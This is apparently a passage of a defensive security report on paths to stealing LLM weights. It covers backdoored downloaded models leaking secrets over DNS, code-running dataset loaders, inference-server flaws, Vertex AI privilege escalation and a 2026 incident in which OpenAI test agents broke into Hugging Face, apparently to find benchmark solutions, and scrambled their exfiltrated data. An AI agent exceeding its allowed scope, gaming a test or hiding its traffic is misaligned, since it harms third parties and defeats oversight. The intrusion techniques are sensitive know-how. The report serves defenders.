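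The controls that worked were outside the model. Removing the command tool stopped the behaviour altogether. When Haryati and Zychlinski instead allowed the DNS server to look up only approved names, the model still tried to send the secrets out, but the server refused the queries and no secret left the network. The server also logged the refused queries. Because the secrets were canary tokens, their appearance in the log was clear evidence of attempted theft, though a log only helps if someone reads it or sets an alarm.

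Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend checking the first tool request in each conversation before the application carries it out. They didn't test this, but they cite a separate project, SilentCall, in which such a monitor caught every tested case of a similar backdoor and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless requests.

The experiment covered one model of modest size. The attack worked only if the secret was in the environment under a known name, the sandbox had a particular lookup program, and the application ran the command without asking the user, as coding agents often do. The result is good evidence that a safe file format and polite behavior in a trial conversation don't establish that downloaded weights are safe, but it doesn't show how many such models are in circulation.

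The attack stole an access key but did not take the weights of the company's own models. To take those, a thief would still need a key that opens the registry or another store. Tarnby's support assistant has no command tool, so this adapter would do nothing there. An engineer's coding assistant running on a downloaded model could leak a registry token, which is one more reason to keep such tokens out of its environment.

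### Datasets that a loader treats as code

A dataset usually comes with a configuration that specifies which files to read and what the columns mean. The loader should treat these entries as values, but some loaders execute parts of the configuration, such as a data-preparation script it names or a template that can call functions. Opening the dataset then runs code supplied by its publisher.

Engineers may not expect an attack through a dataset, since they think of a dataset as something to read. In July 2026, attackers used flaws in dataset handling against Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models and datasets. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, warns more generally that one poisoned data source or model dependency can turn a trusted agent into a route for lateral movement.

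A related flaw, CVE-2026-2472, affected the part of the same Vertex AI SDK that displayed evaluation results in a notebook, the browser-based workspace that data scientists use. According to Google Cloud, an attacker could hide a script in those results or in a dataset, and the notebook would run it. As with the configuration-loading flaw, the software ran something it should only have read. Google fixed the flaw in version 1.131.0, released in December 2025, two months before it published the bulletin. Customers had to install the update themselves.

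Tarnby trains its model on letters from customers. A customer could have planted a script in an email, and it could have run months later if Tarnby's data scientists had viewed the email with the faulty component. This attack would not have required Tarnby to download a stranger's dataset.

How close an attacker gets to the weights by running code through a dataset loader depends on where the loader runs. A fine-tuning job reads the dataset, loads the base model and saves the new weights, often under a single service account, so an attacker who runs code in that job has access to the weights. It is safer to prepare the data in a separate job that can't read model storage and passes on only plain records. Updates fix loaders that execute a configuration by mistake, but if a loader runs scripts by design, someone has to turn that feature off.

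### Flaws in inference servers

An inference server holds the weights in memory, so a bug in the code that handles requests can be enough to expose the model. In August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz described such a case in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used open-source inference server.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker could combine several small faults in the Triton server without logging in. One of Triton's error messages disclosed the name of a private area of memory. A feature that lets clients share memory with the server to speed up large requests then accepted that name without checking whether the area belonged to the client. This let an attacker read and change memory that only the server's own processes should use, and from there potentially take control of the whole server. A less detailed error message or a check on the memory name would have stopped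 this attack.

Wiz puts model theft first among the consequences, ahead of stolen user data, manipulated answers and attacks on other systems in the network. It presents the theft as a possible result of a takeover and withholds the details of the final step. The inference is still strong, because anyone who fully controls the server can read its memory.

The faults were in Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Other backends also rely on it for some tasks, so a company may have been exposed even if it served no Python models. Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fixed version, 25.07, on 4 August. The fix requires updating both the server and the Python backend.

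Other researchers found serious flaws in Triton at about the same time. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two that a remote attacker could use to crash the server and could realistically use to take it over. Both received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 25.07 fixed them. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. It also required no login, and combined with other flaws it could give an attacker full administrator rights. Because researchers independently found several flaws in Triton within a few months, defenders should expect more.

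Some servers are exposed because of their settings. TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch library, has a management interface that administrators use to load new models. In most of its packaged versions before 0.8.2, other machines could reach that interface by default, and anyone who reached it could load a model from any source and run code. Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform also used TorchServe, but Google Cloud says its customers were not affected because the platform never exposed the management interface. It recommended that other TorchServe users update, close the interface to outside connections and restrict the sources of models.

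Tarnby's inference server takes requests only from inside the company's network. A customer can influence the text of a request through an email, but exploiting the Triton flaws required control over the request itself. An attacker would first have to compromise the support assistant or another internal machine. If the server were exposed to the internet, the attacker could skip that step.

### Distance from the weights and the effect of updates

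The table shows how many more moves an attacker must make after a successful entry to read the weights of one of the company's own models.

| Entry | What the attacker has first | Further moves to the weights | Does a software update close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an attacker's bucket | A copy of the uploaded model | None | Yes, SDK 1.148.0 or later, wherever the SDK runs |
| Inference-server flaw | The server and the weights in its memory | None | Yes for known bugs; unsafe settings need separate changes |
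| Pickle file on an inference server | The serving program and its service account | Usually none | No, the company has to stop loading untrusted pickle files |
| Pickle file on an engineer's computer | The engineer's files and saved credentials | Usually one, to the registry or training storage | No, for the same reason |
| Dataset run as code | A notebook or a data-processing job | None in a fine-tuning job, otherwise one or more | Yes for bugs; no if the loader runs scripts by design |
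| Weights trained to misbehave | A secret from the agent's environment | One or more, depending on what the secret opens | No |

The upload flaw is the shortest route because the victim's own software moves the files out of the network. With the other entries with no further moves, the attacker still has to exfiltrate the files. Those entries also tend to be harder to reach from outside than a chatbot that reads email, provided the company keeps its inference servers and training jobs off the internet.

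Updates work best against the most direct routes, but only if companies install them quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* reports that flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of the main entry routes into Google Cloud environments in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation fell from weeks to days. These figures cover all kinds of software, and the flaw attackers used most was in a web framework. But an unpatched inference server on the internet would face the same attackers, and monthly updates would be too slow to protect it.

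Attackers can also get in through a software update. In spring 2026, Google Cloud changed its SDK to exclude compromised versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to different models. A build job that always fetched the newest version could have installed the attacker's code automatically. Companies should pin the exact version of each library their jobs install and have someone approve every change. For security fixes to an inference server, that approval should take hours rather than weeks.

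## How permissions carry an attacker from the foothold to the weights

An attacker with a foothold has the permissions of the identity that the compromised system runs under. Those permissions may include access to the weights, or they may let the attacker use another identity that has it. Software updates may not prevent this, because every system along the way can be working as designed.

Much of the detailed public research on this link concerns Google Cloud, where security companies have described several such paths since 2024. Other large cloud providers also give software its own identities and temporary credentials, but their accounts and defaults differ.

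### How software proves its identity

A program that runs unattended has nobody to type a password, so it uses a service account. On Google Cloud, an administrator can attach one service account to many virtual machines, but each machine can have only one. Programs on the same machine therefore normally share an identity. Machines with the same account have the same rights, so an attacker can target the least protected machine.

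The machine doesn't have to store a password for the account. A program can request an access token from the metadata server, an internal service that the machine can reach. Other cloud services accept this token as proof of identity. Each token has scopes, which limit the services it works with. By default, Google Cloud issues a token with all the scopes of the machine's account. Even if a developer's program requests a narrower token, an attacker on the same machine can request the full one.

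The metadata server can't distinguish the serving software from malicious code it has just loaded, because both send the same request from the same place. The malicious code therefore has the same permissions as the workload it runs in, meaning the program or group of programs that does a particular job. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* states that an AI agent can access everything its service account has permission to access.

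Google also creates some accounts, called Google Cloud service agents, for its own services. They appear in a customer's project automatically and typically have some access to the customer's resources. A training service, for example, needs to read the training data. Administrators can easily overlook them. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* tells administrators to find these agents' roles by ticking a box on the permissions page that includes the roles Google has granted.

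#### Links between cloud and cluster

Many companies serve models on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each program is packaged with the software it needs into an image, and a running copy of an image is called a container. Kubernetes has its own service accounts, which the cloud's storage service doesn't recognise until someone links the two systems.

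On Google Cloud, this link is called Workload Identity Federation. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains that the feature registers the cluster as an identity provider, so the cloud's permission system accepts identities from the cluster. A program in the cluster can then get a Google Cloud token in its own name, or use a cloud service account that its cluster account may impersonate.

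This is safer than keeping a permanent key in the cluster, where an intruder could find it and use it until someone revoked it. A company can also limit access to a single storage bucket. But a link that grants broad access lets an attacker with an identity in one system act in the other.

### ModeLeak

In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described two flaws in Vertex AI. The researchers tested both in their own environment, and Google had fixed them by publication.

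#### A training job with access to all storage

Vertex AI customers can train or tune a model with their own code in what Google calls a custom job. The job runs under an account called the Custom Code Service Agent, in a tenant project that Google manages for the customer. Unit 42 started with only the permission to create custom jobs. It submitted a job whose image contained a backdoor and took the service agent's credentials once the job was running.

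The service agent could create, read, change and delete any storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also read all BigQuery tables and list all service accounts. SC Media noted that these rights went far beyond what someone needed to launch the job.

Unit 42 doesn't report copying a model this way, but an attacker could have read or replaced any weights in the project's buckets, because the account had both read and write access. Restricting the account to one job's data and output would have prevented the escalation. The attacker could still have accessed that job's own files, because a training job needs them to run.

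#### A model that exposed the other models

To exploit the second flaw, Unit 42 exported an ordinary model from the registry. The export included a settings file that named the image used to run the model. Unit 42 replaced that image with one containing a backdoor, then imported the altered model and deployed it. In a real attack, a data scientist might import such a model from a public repository. Checking the format of the weights wouldn't have revealed the attack, because the malicious code was in the image.

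The code ran in a tenant project under a service account for online predictions. It reached the other models in four steps:

| What Unit 42 did | What made it possible | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the tenant project's three clusters | The account could see resources outside its own deployment | Limiting the account to one deployment |
| Obtained credentials for the clusters | Identity federation linked the cloud account to accounts in several clusters | Linking it only to the part of the cluster that ran this model |
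| Downloaded the images of other deployments | The account could read every deployment's image store | Separate read rights for each image store |
| Copied model files and adapters from storage | The account could view every bucket in the tenant project | Separate read rights for each bucket |

The account had read-only access. Unit 42 tried to create, change and delete things in the cluster, and to run commands there, but lacked permission each time. Read-only access protects a model against tampering, but it didn't prevent the theft, because copying a file requires only the right to read it.

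Unit 42 obtained the images and files of all the conventional machine-learning models deployed in the project, including other teams' models. It also took adapters from the fine-tuned LLMs. Unit 42 mentions stealing LLMs in its summary, but the LLM files it shows are adapters, and it doesn't report taking a base LLM or show the adapters working outside Vertex AI. An adapter for a base model that anyone can download would be more useful to a thief than one for a model that only Google can run.

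Google had disabled the export button for the tuned LLM in its web console, but the account could still read the storage bucket that held the adapter. A company that blocks exports from its registry has to apply the same restriction to the storage that holds the files.

Unit 42 says Google's fixes eliminated these specific issues but doesn't explain what Google changed. It advises companies to let very few people deploy models into a project that contains sensitive ones.

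### Double Agents

Researchers from two companies reported similar problems in Vertex AI in 2026. The security company XM Cyber published *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) in January, and Unit 42 published *Double Agents* in March.

#### The default identity of a deployed agent

Unit 42 built an AI agent and deployed it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. One of the AI agent's tools returned the credentials of the service agent that the AI agent ran under by default. With these credentials, Unit 42 could read all the data in the storage buckets of the customer's project. Unit 42 doesn't report taking any weights, but an attacker with the same access could have copied any model files kept in those buckets.

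The credentials also opened private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't reach. Unit 42 downloaded images that form the core of the agent service. Google confirmed that other controls stop the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker couldn't have used this access to plant code in other customers' agents.

The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The account had no permissions for those services by default, so the scopes alone didn't give Unit 42 access to anyone's email. Unit 42 still criticised the scopes because customers couldn't narrow them and a later mistake in the permissions would have had wider effects.

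Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself and didn't test prompt injection. An outsider who sends hostile text to an honestly built agent would first need that agent to have a tool that runs code or otherwise discloses the credentials. The research applies more directly to a developer who deploys a stranger's ready-made agent.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google updated its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. Google also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account that has only the permissions the agent needs. According to Unit 42, Google also changed the deployment process, so the original test code may no longer work.

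#### From limited roles to broader ones

Shparaga and Hasson started with the permissions of a project user. In their first case, a user who could update an existing agent added code to one of its tools, a currency converter. The code ran under the agent's default identity, which could read stored chats, the agent's memory and the contents of storage buckets.

Their second case concerned Ray, a software library for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with Vertex AI's Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could get full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could take the credentials of the Custom Code Service Agent, the same account as in ModeLeak, and use them to read and write in storage and BigQuery. The token's scopes blocked operations on accounts and permissions, so the user could not go further that way.

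Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team. The defaults were still in place when they published.

### Why the pattern returned after the 2024 fixes

In both ModeLeak and the 2026 research, the attackers got code to run in a Google-managed workload, then used an account with broader rights than their own. The 2026 research doesn't show that Google's earlier fixes failed, because neither report repeats a ModeLeak attack, and Agent Engine and Ray are separate features. Google closed particular routes to the Custom Code Service Agent, but Shparaga and Hasson found another, and the account still had access to the project's storage. Google Cloud's documentation still names it as the default account for training containers.

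The same pattern appears outside Vertex AI. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes a flaw in Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots, that let a user with access to a Dialogflow agent take over its service agent. The advisory calls this a critical privilege escalation but carries the severity label "Low", so a team that prioritizes by severity label might never have looked at it. In the Pickle in the Middle research, too, a serving container's token could read other deployments' models.

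There is a case for Google's position, because a managed service can't process a customer's data without access to it, and a very narrow default wouldn't work for many customers. A company presumably also trusts the people it allows to deploy code. This argument is weaker for Ray, where a user with a viewing role gained write access. It also doesn't cover a downloaded model or agent, because the person deploying the code didn't write it.

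Until the defaults change, companies should treat permission to deploy or update a job, model or agent as permission to use everything the workload's account can reach. Administrators should look up that account before granting such a permission.

### A separate identity for each workload

If each workload has its own account, an attacker who controls one workload doesn't automatically get the rights of the others. Google Cloud customers can assign a custom service account to a training job, a deployed model or an agent. Google Cloud lists several limits:

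- For batch inference, which runs a model over a large stored set of inputs, the platform still uses Google's service agent to access storage and BigQuery.
- The platform fetches images under its default account, even if the workload has a custom one.
- A project can have at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service. A company with more workloads has to share accounts or divide the work among projects.

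A company that keeps the default account for a deployed model can't change that account's permissions. Google says the account can read the model's own files and tells developers not to rely on any other permissions. This advice helps developers avoid broken software, but the account may still have others.

In April 2026, Google announced that customers can give every agent a unique cryptographic identity, which makes its actions traceable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that the agent's tokens work only in the environment where the agent runs, so using a copied token elsewhere produces an error. This would have obstructed the credential theft in Double Agents, but an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests from inside its environment.

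The company has to choose this identity when it creates the agent, and Google's access guide still labels the feature a preview. Customers can also turn off the restriction on tokens, though Google strongly discourages doing so.

Administrators can lose much of the benefit by granting rights to agents in bulk. Google's system lets them give a role to every agent in a project, or in the whole organisation, with one rule. Google suggests this for common needs such as logging, but recommends individual grants for access to data. Read access to model storage is access to data, so it belongs with the individual grants.

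### Narrow read rights on the registry

A permission granted on a whole project, rather than on a single resource, covers everything in the project, including models that the company adds later. Google Cloud warns that its ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a user or program needs, and recommends custom roles. One of its examples is a role that lets an account request predictions from a model but not control the endpoint that serves it, which is nearly all the access that an application such as a support assistant needs.

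Companies can add a boundary that limits which resources an agent may access, whatever other permissions it has. This protects against a common mistake, where someone later gives an account a broad role to fix an urgent problem and forgets to remove it.

Some workloads still have to read the weights, however narrow the permissions.

#### Example – permissions at Tarnby Parcels

Suppose Tarnby gives each of its workloads a separate service account and sets up a workload for trying out models its engineers download.

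| Workload | Access it needs | What an attacker who controls it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | The inference server and the assistant's four tools | Customer data, but no weights |
| Inference server | Read access to the approved model | The approved model |
| Fine-tuning job | The prepared letters, the base model and its own output storage | The letters, the base model and the weights in that storage |
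| Nightly backup | Read access to the registry and write access to the backup store | Every model in the registry |
| Trial of a downloaded model | That model and some invented test emails | Nothing of value to Tarnby |

The backup job is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with AI. An attacker who reaches it can copy the model without touching the inference server. Tarnby should protect the machine that runs the backups as carefully as the inference server, and should not use it for other work.

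The fine-tuning account could have fewer permissions. If the job only needs to write its results, Tarnby can deny it read access to the weights from earlier runs. But a job that saves its progress and resumes after a crash needs to read its own files, so Tarnby could give each run a separate folder.

### Short-lived credentials

Google Cloud's short-lived tokens expire after one hour by default, so an attacker who finds one in an old log file normally can't use it.

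Token expiry helps much less against an attacker who is still inside the workload, because the metadata server will issue a new token when the old one runs out, as it does for the legitimate program. An hour may also be enough time to steal the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which can be copied in about 19 minutes at a steady one gigabit per second.

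Shortening the lifetime of credentials is therefore a poor substitute for narrowing their permissions. It helps most where credentials tend to leak, such as build logs, notebooks and engineers' computers.

### Separate projects for untrusted models

Unit 42 recommends keeping test environments separate from production and validating every model before deployment. In ModeLeak, the malicious model could copy the others because they shared a project. In a project without valuable models, it could have copied little of value, provided that its account had no rights outside that project.

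The test and production projects also have to stay separate when a company moves an approved model into production. When a company copies a model between projects on Google's platform, a custom account used for the copying has to belong to the destination project. The production project can therefore fetch the model from the test project, and nothing in the test project needs access to production. A shared account with rights in both projects would give an attacker a way to move from one to the other.

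Once a company approves a model, it usually runs that model alongside its others, but the review may have missed something, as the experiment with the trained-in backdoor showed. If a company can't establish what a model's image contains or how the model behaves with tools, it should keep that model in a separate project permanently. This costs more and may require duplicate monitoring, but it doesn't depend on the review having found everything.

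### Encrypted weights

Google encrypts stored data by default, and Google Cloud lets customers manage their own encryption keys for deployed agents. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or otherwise gets the raw data. It does little against an attacker with a valid service account, because the storage service decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. Even when a customer uses their own key, some operational data stays under Google's default encryption, including environment variables, where developers sometimes put passwords.

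A company can also encrypt the weights file itself before storing it, and give the key only to the inference server. Backup jobs and most other accounts can then handle the file but not use it. In ModeLeak, this could have made the copied files useless, as long as the malicious model's account couldn't get the key. The company should keep the key in a separate system with its own permissions and logs.

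Encrypting the weights file doesn't stop an attacker who controls the inference server, because the attacker can request the key as the server does or read the decrypted weights from memory.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a program uses it. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted and isolates it from other software on the machine. An administrator who copies that memory from outside gets unreadable data. LLMs run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU and its connection to the main processor need protection too.

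The system becomes more useful when the company ties the encryption key to a check called attestation. It works in three steps:

1. The hardware produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded.
2. A separate key service compares the statement with the version that the company has approved.
3. If they match, the key service releases the key, and the inference server decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

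A server running altered software doesn't receive the decryption key, so an attacker can't simply copy the encrypted weights to another machine and run them there. The company has to update the approved software version with every release, and the protection has little value if the team turns the check off whenever a release is urgent.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it has bugs. An attacker who takes over the inference server through a faulty request is inside the protected area and can read the weights there, as can a malicious image that the company approved by mistake. Confidential computing also doesn't protect an unencrypted copy in a bucket, which is where Unit 42 found the adapters.

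Researchers have also attacked the hardware protection. Some attacks use side channels, such as the timing of memory access. Others, including several published in 2025, use a small device between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the data that passes through. The most serious of these recover the keys that sign attestation statements. An attacker with such a signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the key service may then release the key to the weights.

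Attacks with such a device require physical access to the machine, so they matter most to a company that rents hardware from a provider whose staff it doesn't fully trust. An attacker who got in through a prompt injection or a malicious model lacks that access and would more likely look for an account that can read an unencrypted copy of the weights. Most companies should therefore restrict those accounts before they invest in confidential computing.

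## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the record of real cases

Most of the research on cloud permissions used test environments that the researchers set up themselves. In July 2026, an intruder followed a similar route through Hugging Face's live systems, getting in through two flaws in how the company processed datasets. Less than 13 hours after first running code there, the intruder had administrator rights on several clusters.

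OpenAI later determined that the intruder was a group of AI agents running on two of its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability. Both companies believe the agents were looking for the solutions to that test, a benchmark called ExploitGym.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack in detail. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reprints that report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

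### Two flaws in dataset processing

Hugging Face runs programs called workers on its production machines to open the datasets people upload, so that visitors can search them and look at a few rows. The workers have to open files from strangers, and Hugging Face considers this kind of data processing the place where AI platforms are uniquely exposed.

The first flaw let the agents read files on the worker. A dataset can refer to data stored in a separate file, and the loader followed such references even when they led to the worker's own files. The agents uploaded a dataset with references of this kind, and the service returned the worker's source code and the secrets in its environment as if they were part of the dataset. Hugging Face's check on data sources covered only remote addresses, so, as the news site Forkast explains, reading a local file never triggered it. Limiting the loader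 to the dataset's own files would have closed the flaw, and keeping secrets out of the worker's environment would have left much less to expose.

The second flaw let the agents run code, because the loader evaluated part of a dataset's settings as a template that could call functions on the worker. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The disclosure of 16 July described both flaws as ways to run code. According to Elastic, a security software company, the later timeline clarified that the agents first read files and then ran code. The difference matters to defenders because a worker that was blocked from running any code from a dataset could still have leaked its credentials through the first flaw.

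### From one worker to several clusters

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that after gaining entry, the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials they found along the way.

The worker could reach the cloud's metadata service, which gave the agents temporary credentials for the machine. They then gained full control of a machine by starting a container with rights over its host. A Kubernetes admission policy can refuse containers with such rights, but Forkast reports that no policy blocked this one. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, adds that the agents soon had copies of their software on eleven machines.

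The agents made their largest gain late on Saturday 11 July. The worker's service account could read the credential of a connector, part of the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Somebody setting up the connector had mistakenly added its account to Kubernetes' unrestricted administrator group. According to noze, this credential gave the agents administrator access to several internal clusters. OpenAI lists administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and, in another, a container with control of its host machine, so the two companies differ somewhat on how far the access extended.

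The agents also collected a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN) and the signing key its systems used to issue identity tokens. With the signing key, they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

| Weakness | What the agents gained | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The loader read local files | The worker's secrets and source code | Reading only the dataset's own files |
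| The loader evaluated settings as a template | Code running on the worker | Treating settings as plain values |
| Workers could reach the metadata service | The machine's temporary credentials | Blocking that service for workers |
| The cluster accepted a container with rights over its host | Full control of a machine | An admission policy |
| A shared connector had administrator rights | Administrator access to other clusters | A narrow role for the connector |
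| The cluster's secrets included a signing key | Valid tokens made by the agents | Keeping the key in a separate signing service |
| A workload held a VPN key | Access to the internal network | Keeping the key out of workloads |

Only the first two weaknesses involve AI. The other five could exist in any cluster, and fixing the connector's role alone would have removed the widest access.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. But the agents read one secret that contained 136 keys. If the company had stored those keys separately, with separate permissions, one successful read would have exposed only one of them.

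Administrator rights on a cluster also undo the separation between service accounts. Suppose Tarnby ran its support assistant, inference server and backup job in one cluster, each under its own account with limited permissions. An attacker with administrator rights could start a container under any of those accounts, including the two that read the registry. Tarnby would have to protect its cluster administrators' credentials as strictly as the weights, or run the inference server and backup job in a separate cluster.

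### The scale of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters of related activity. The daily counts, which noze reproduces, add up to 17,613:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entry, control of machines and clusters |
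| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, use of stolen credentials, source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removal of data, attempts to keep access, cleaning up |

The agents spent only about two and a half of these days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Dubach says the company corrected this point after publication. The 84 denied operations, which would be about 0.5% of all recovered actions, include only refusals at certain stores. They don't measure the attack's failure rate, because an attacker that tries many approaches will also fail in ways that no access control records as a denial.

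The number of actions matters mainly because of its effect on defenders. A human intruder could have found and used the same weaknesses but would probably have needed longer, and each extra day would have given someone another chance to notice. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a blog post named after the report, quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The company adds that agents can test more paths and replace a failed one faster, and that they leave defenders far more evidence to sort through.

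### Detection and repair

Hugging Face uses an LLM to sort its security alerts and credits it with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. According to noze, several security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of their alerts, so the signals were not connected while the agents were moving. Much of the movement also took place over a weekend. The security team cut the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

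The agents had split, compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs afterwards found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators recovered the rest after working out the scrambling key. A company that searches its logs for known passwords after an intrusion could therefore badly underestimate how many it has to replace.

The investigators first tried commercial AI models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack material. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

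The company closed both dataset flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters and, as noze reports, blocked the metadata service for all workloads in the affected cluster. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day.

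These repairs go well beyond the entry point. If Hugging Face had fixed only the loader, the next attacker who got in another way would have found the same metadata service, and any stolen key would still have worked.

### What the agents accessed

Hugging Face first disclosed access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. Its later report said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. An early version of that report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said these datasets contained the challenge solutions. Hugging Face has since revised this to say only that the names and files suggest a connection to the challenges. The agents also read an internal database and some records of users' searches.

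OpenAI's account adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to one private repository, which started an automated build, and then closed the proposal before anything went into production.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. Network records ruled out a bulk copy of the internal database. Dubach warns that even if the logs Hugging Face reviewed show no bulk extraction, some data may still have been taken.

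The agents certainly did take some data. They encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a company that monitors such threats, describes 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The company retrieved 510 of them, including largely intact stolen files. The repositories cover less than nine hours of the attack, so they are only a sample of what the agents moved.

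### How close the agents came to model weights

The intrusion covers the first three steps on the path to model theft. It shows that an outsider can start from a flaw in software built for AI work and gain administrator rights at a company that hosts other people's models. Before July 2026, the best evidence for this came from researchers, who often started with an account or a permission that an outsider would not have. In this case, Hugging Face's dataset service accepted files from anyone with an upload account, and the agents used credentials that users had accidentally published.

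The agents didn't use prompt injection to enter, and no model at Hugging Face followed hidden instructions. A company could have solved prompt injection and still had both flaws. The weights weren't the target either, and Hugging Face reports no theft of models.

One detail brings the case close to the fourth link. OpenAI reports that an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing key to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Customers keep private models as well as datasets in such accounts, and a token of this kind might have opened a model just as easily, though nobody has reported an attempt. Many adapters are smaller than that file, but a model with 70 billion weights, at 140 gigabytes, is nearly 200 times as large. Neither company describes an incident in which the agents took anything that large.

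Dubach rightly points out that one unusual test cannot show how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. The test was unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial models have and the agents shared their findings with one another. The case is still strong evidence about the defences, because the weaknesses existed before the intrusion and other attackers could have used them.

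### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Complete sets of LLM weights have leaked before, in ways that had nothing to do with a flaw in an LLM application.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Most likely, a person with approved access passed them on. Nobody needed to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had sent the files out itself.

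In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed how much its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. The copy was quantised, which means that each weight is stored in fewer bits. This makes the files smaller and usually makes the answers slightly worse.

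In both cases the owner had already given the files to people outside the company. Permissions on the owner's registry can't protect a copy on a customer's server. An owner could keep the weights and let customers query the model through an API, or it could mark each customer's copy to help trace a leak. Mensch said the leaked model carried a watermark, but that only helps find the source after a leak.

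### Prompt injection and stolen weights

The best-documented cases each cover a different part of the path:

| Case | How it began | Weights taken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably a recipient with approved access | Complete models |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer | A quantised copy of one model |
| ModeLeak, 2024 | Researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test environment | Conventional models and LLM adapters |
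| Hugging Face, 2026 | Flaws in dataset processing | None reported |

None of these cases started with a prompt injection, and the 36 prompt-injection cases that Brodt and colleagues collected include none in which an attacker copied a model.

This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Brodt and colleagues' collection stops in January 2026, and many of its cases are demonstrations that did not need to go further. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice may not want to disclose the theft, or may not know how the thief first got in.

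Each step has occurred separately: the foothold through injection in the Devin case, the movement at Hugging Face, and the copying of models in ModeLeak. To combine them in one theft, an attacker would need an agent that runs commands on a machine whose credentials lead to the weights. Many engineers' computers probably fit this description. A company can check its own computers by listing the coding agents that run under accounts with access to model storage.

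## Getting the weights out and being caught doing it

An attacker who can read the weights still has to move them out of the owner's network. A full LLM is a very large file, and moving it may take long enough for someone to notice. The file's size only helps the owner if something limits how fast data can leave, because a fast, unrestricted connection can carry a large model out in minutes.

Adapters get almost no protection from their size. Sizes vary, but a 200-megabyte adapter would take under two seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection, and staff at most companies send files that large every day. An owner whose adapters leak, as they did in the ModeLeak research, can't expect the transfer itself to attract attention.

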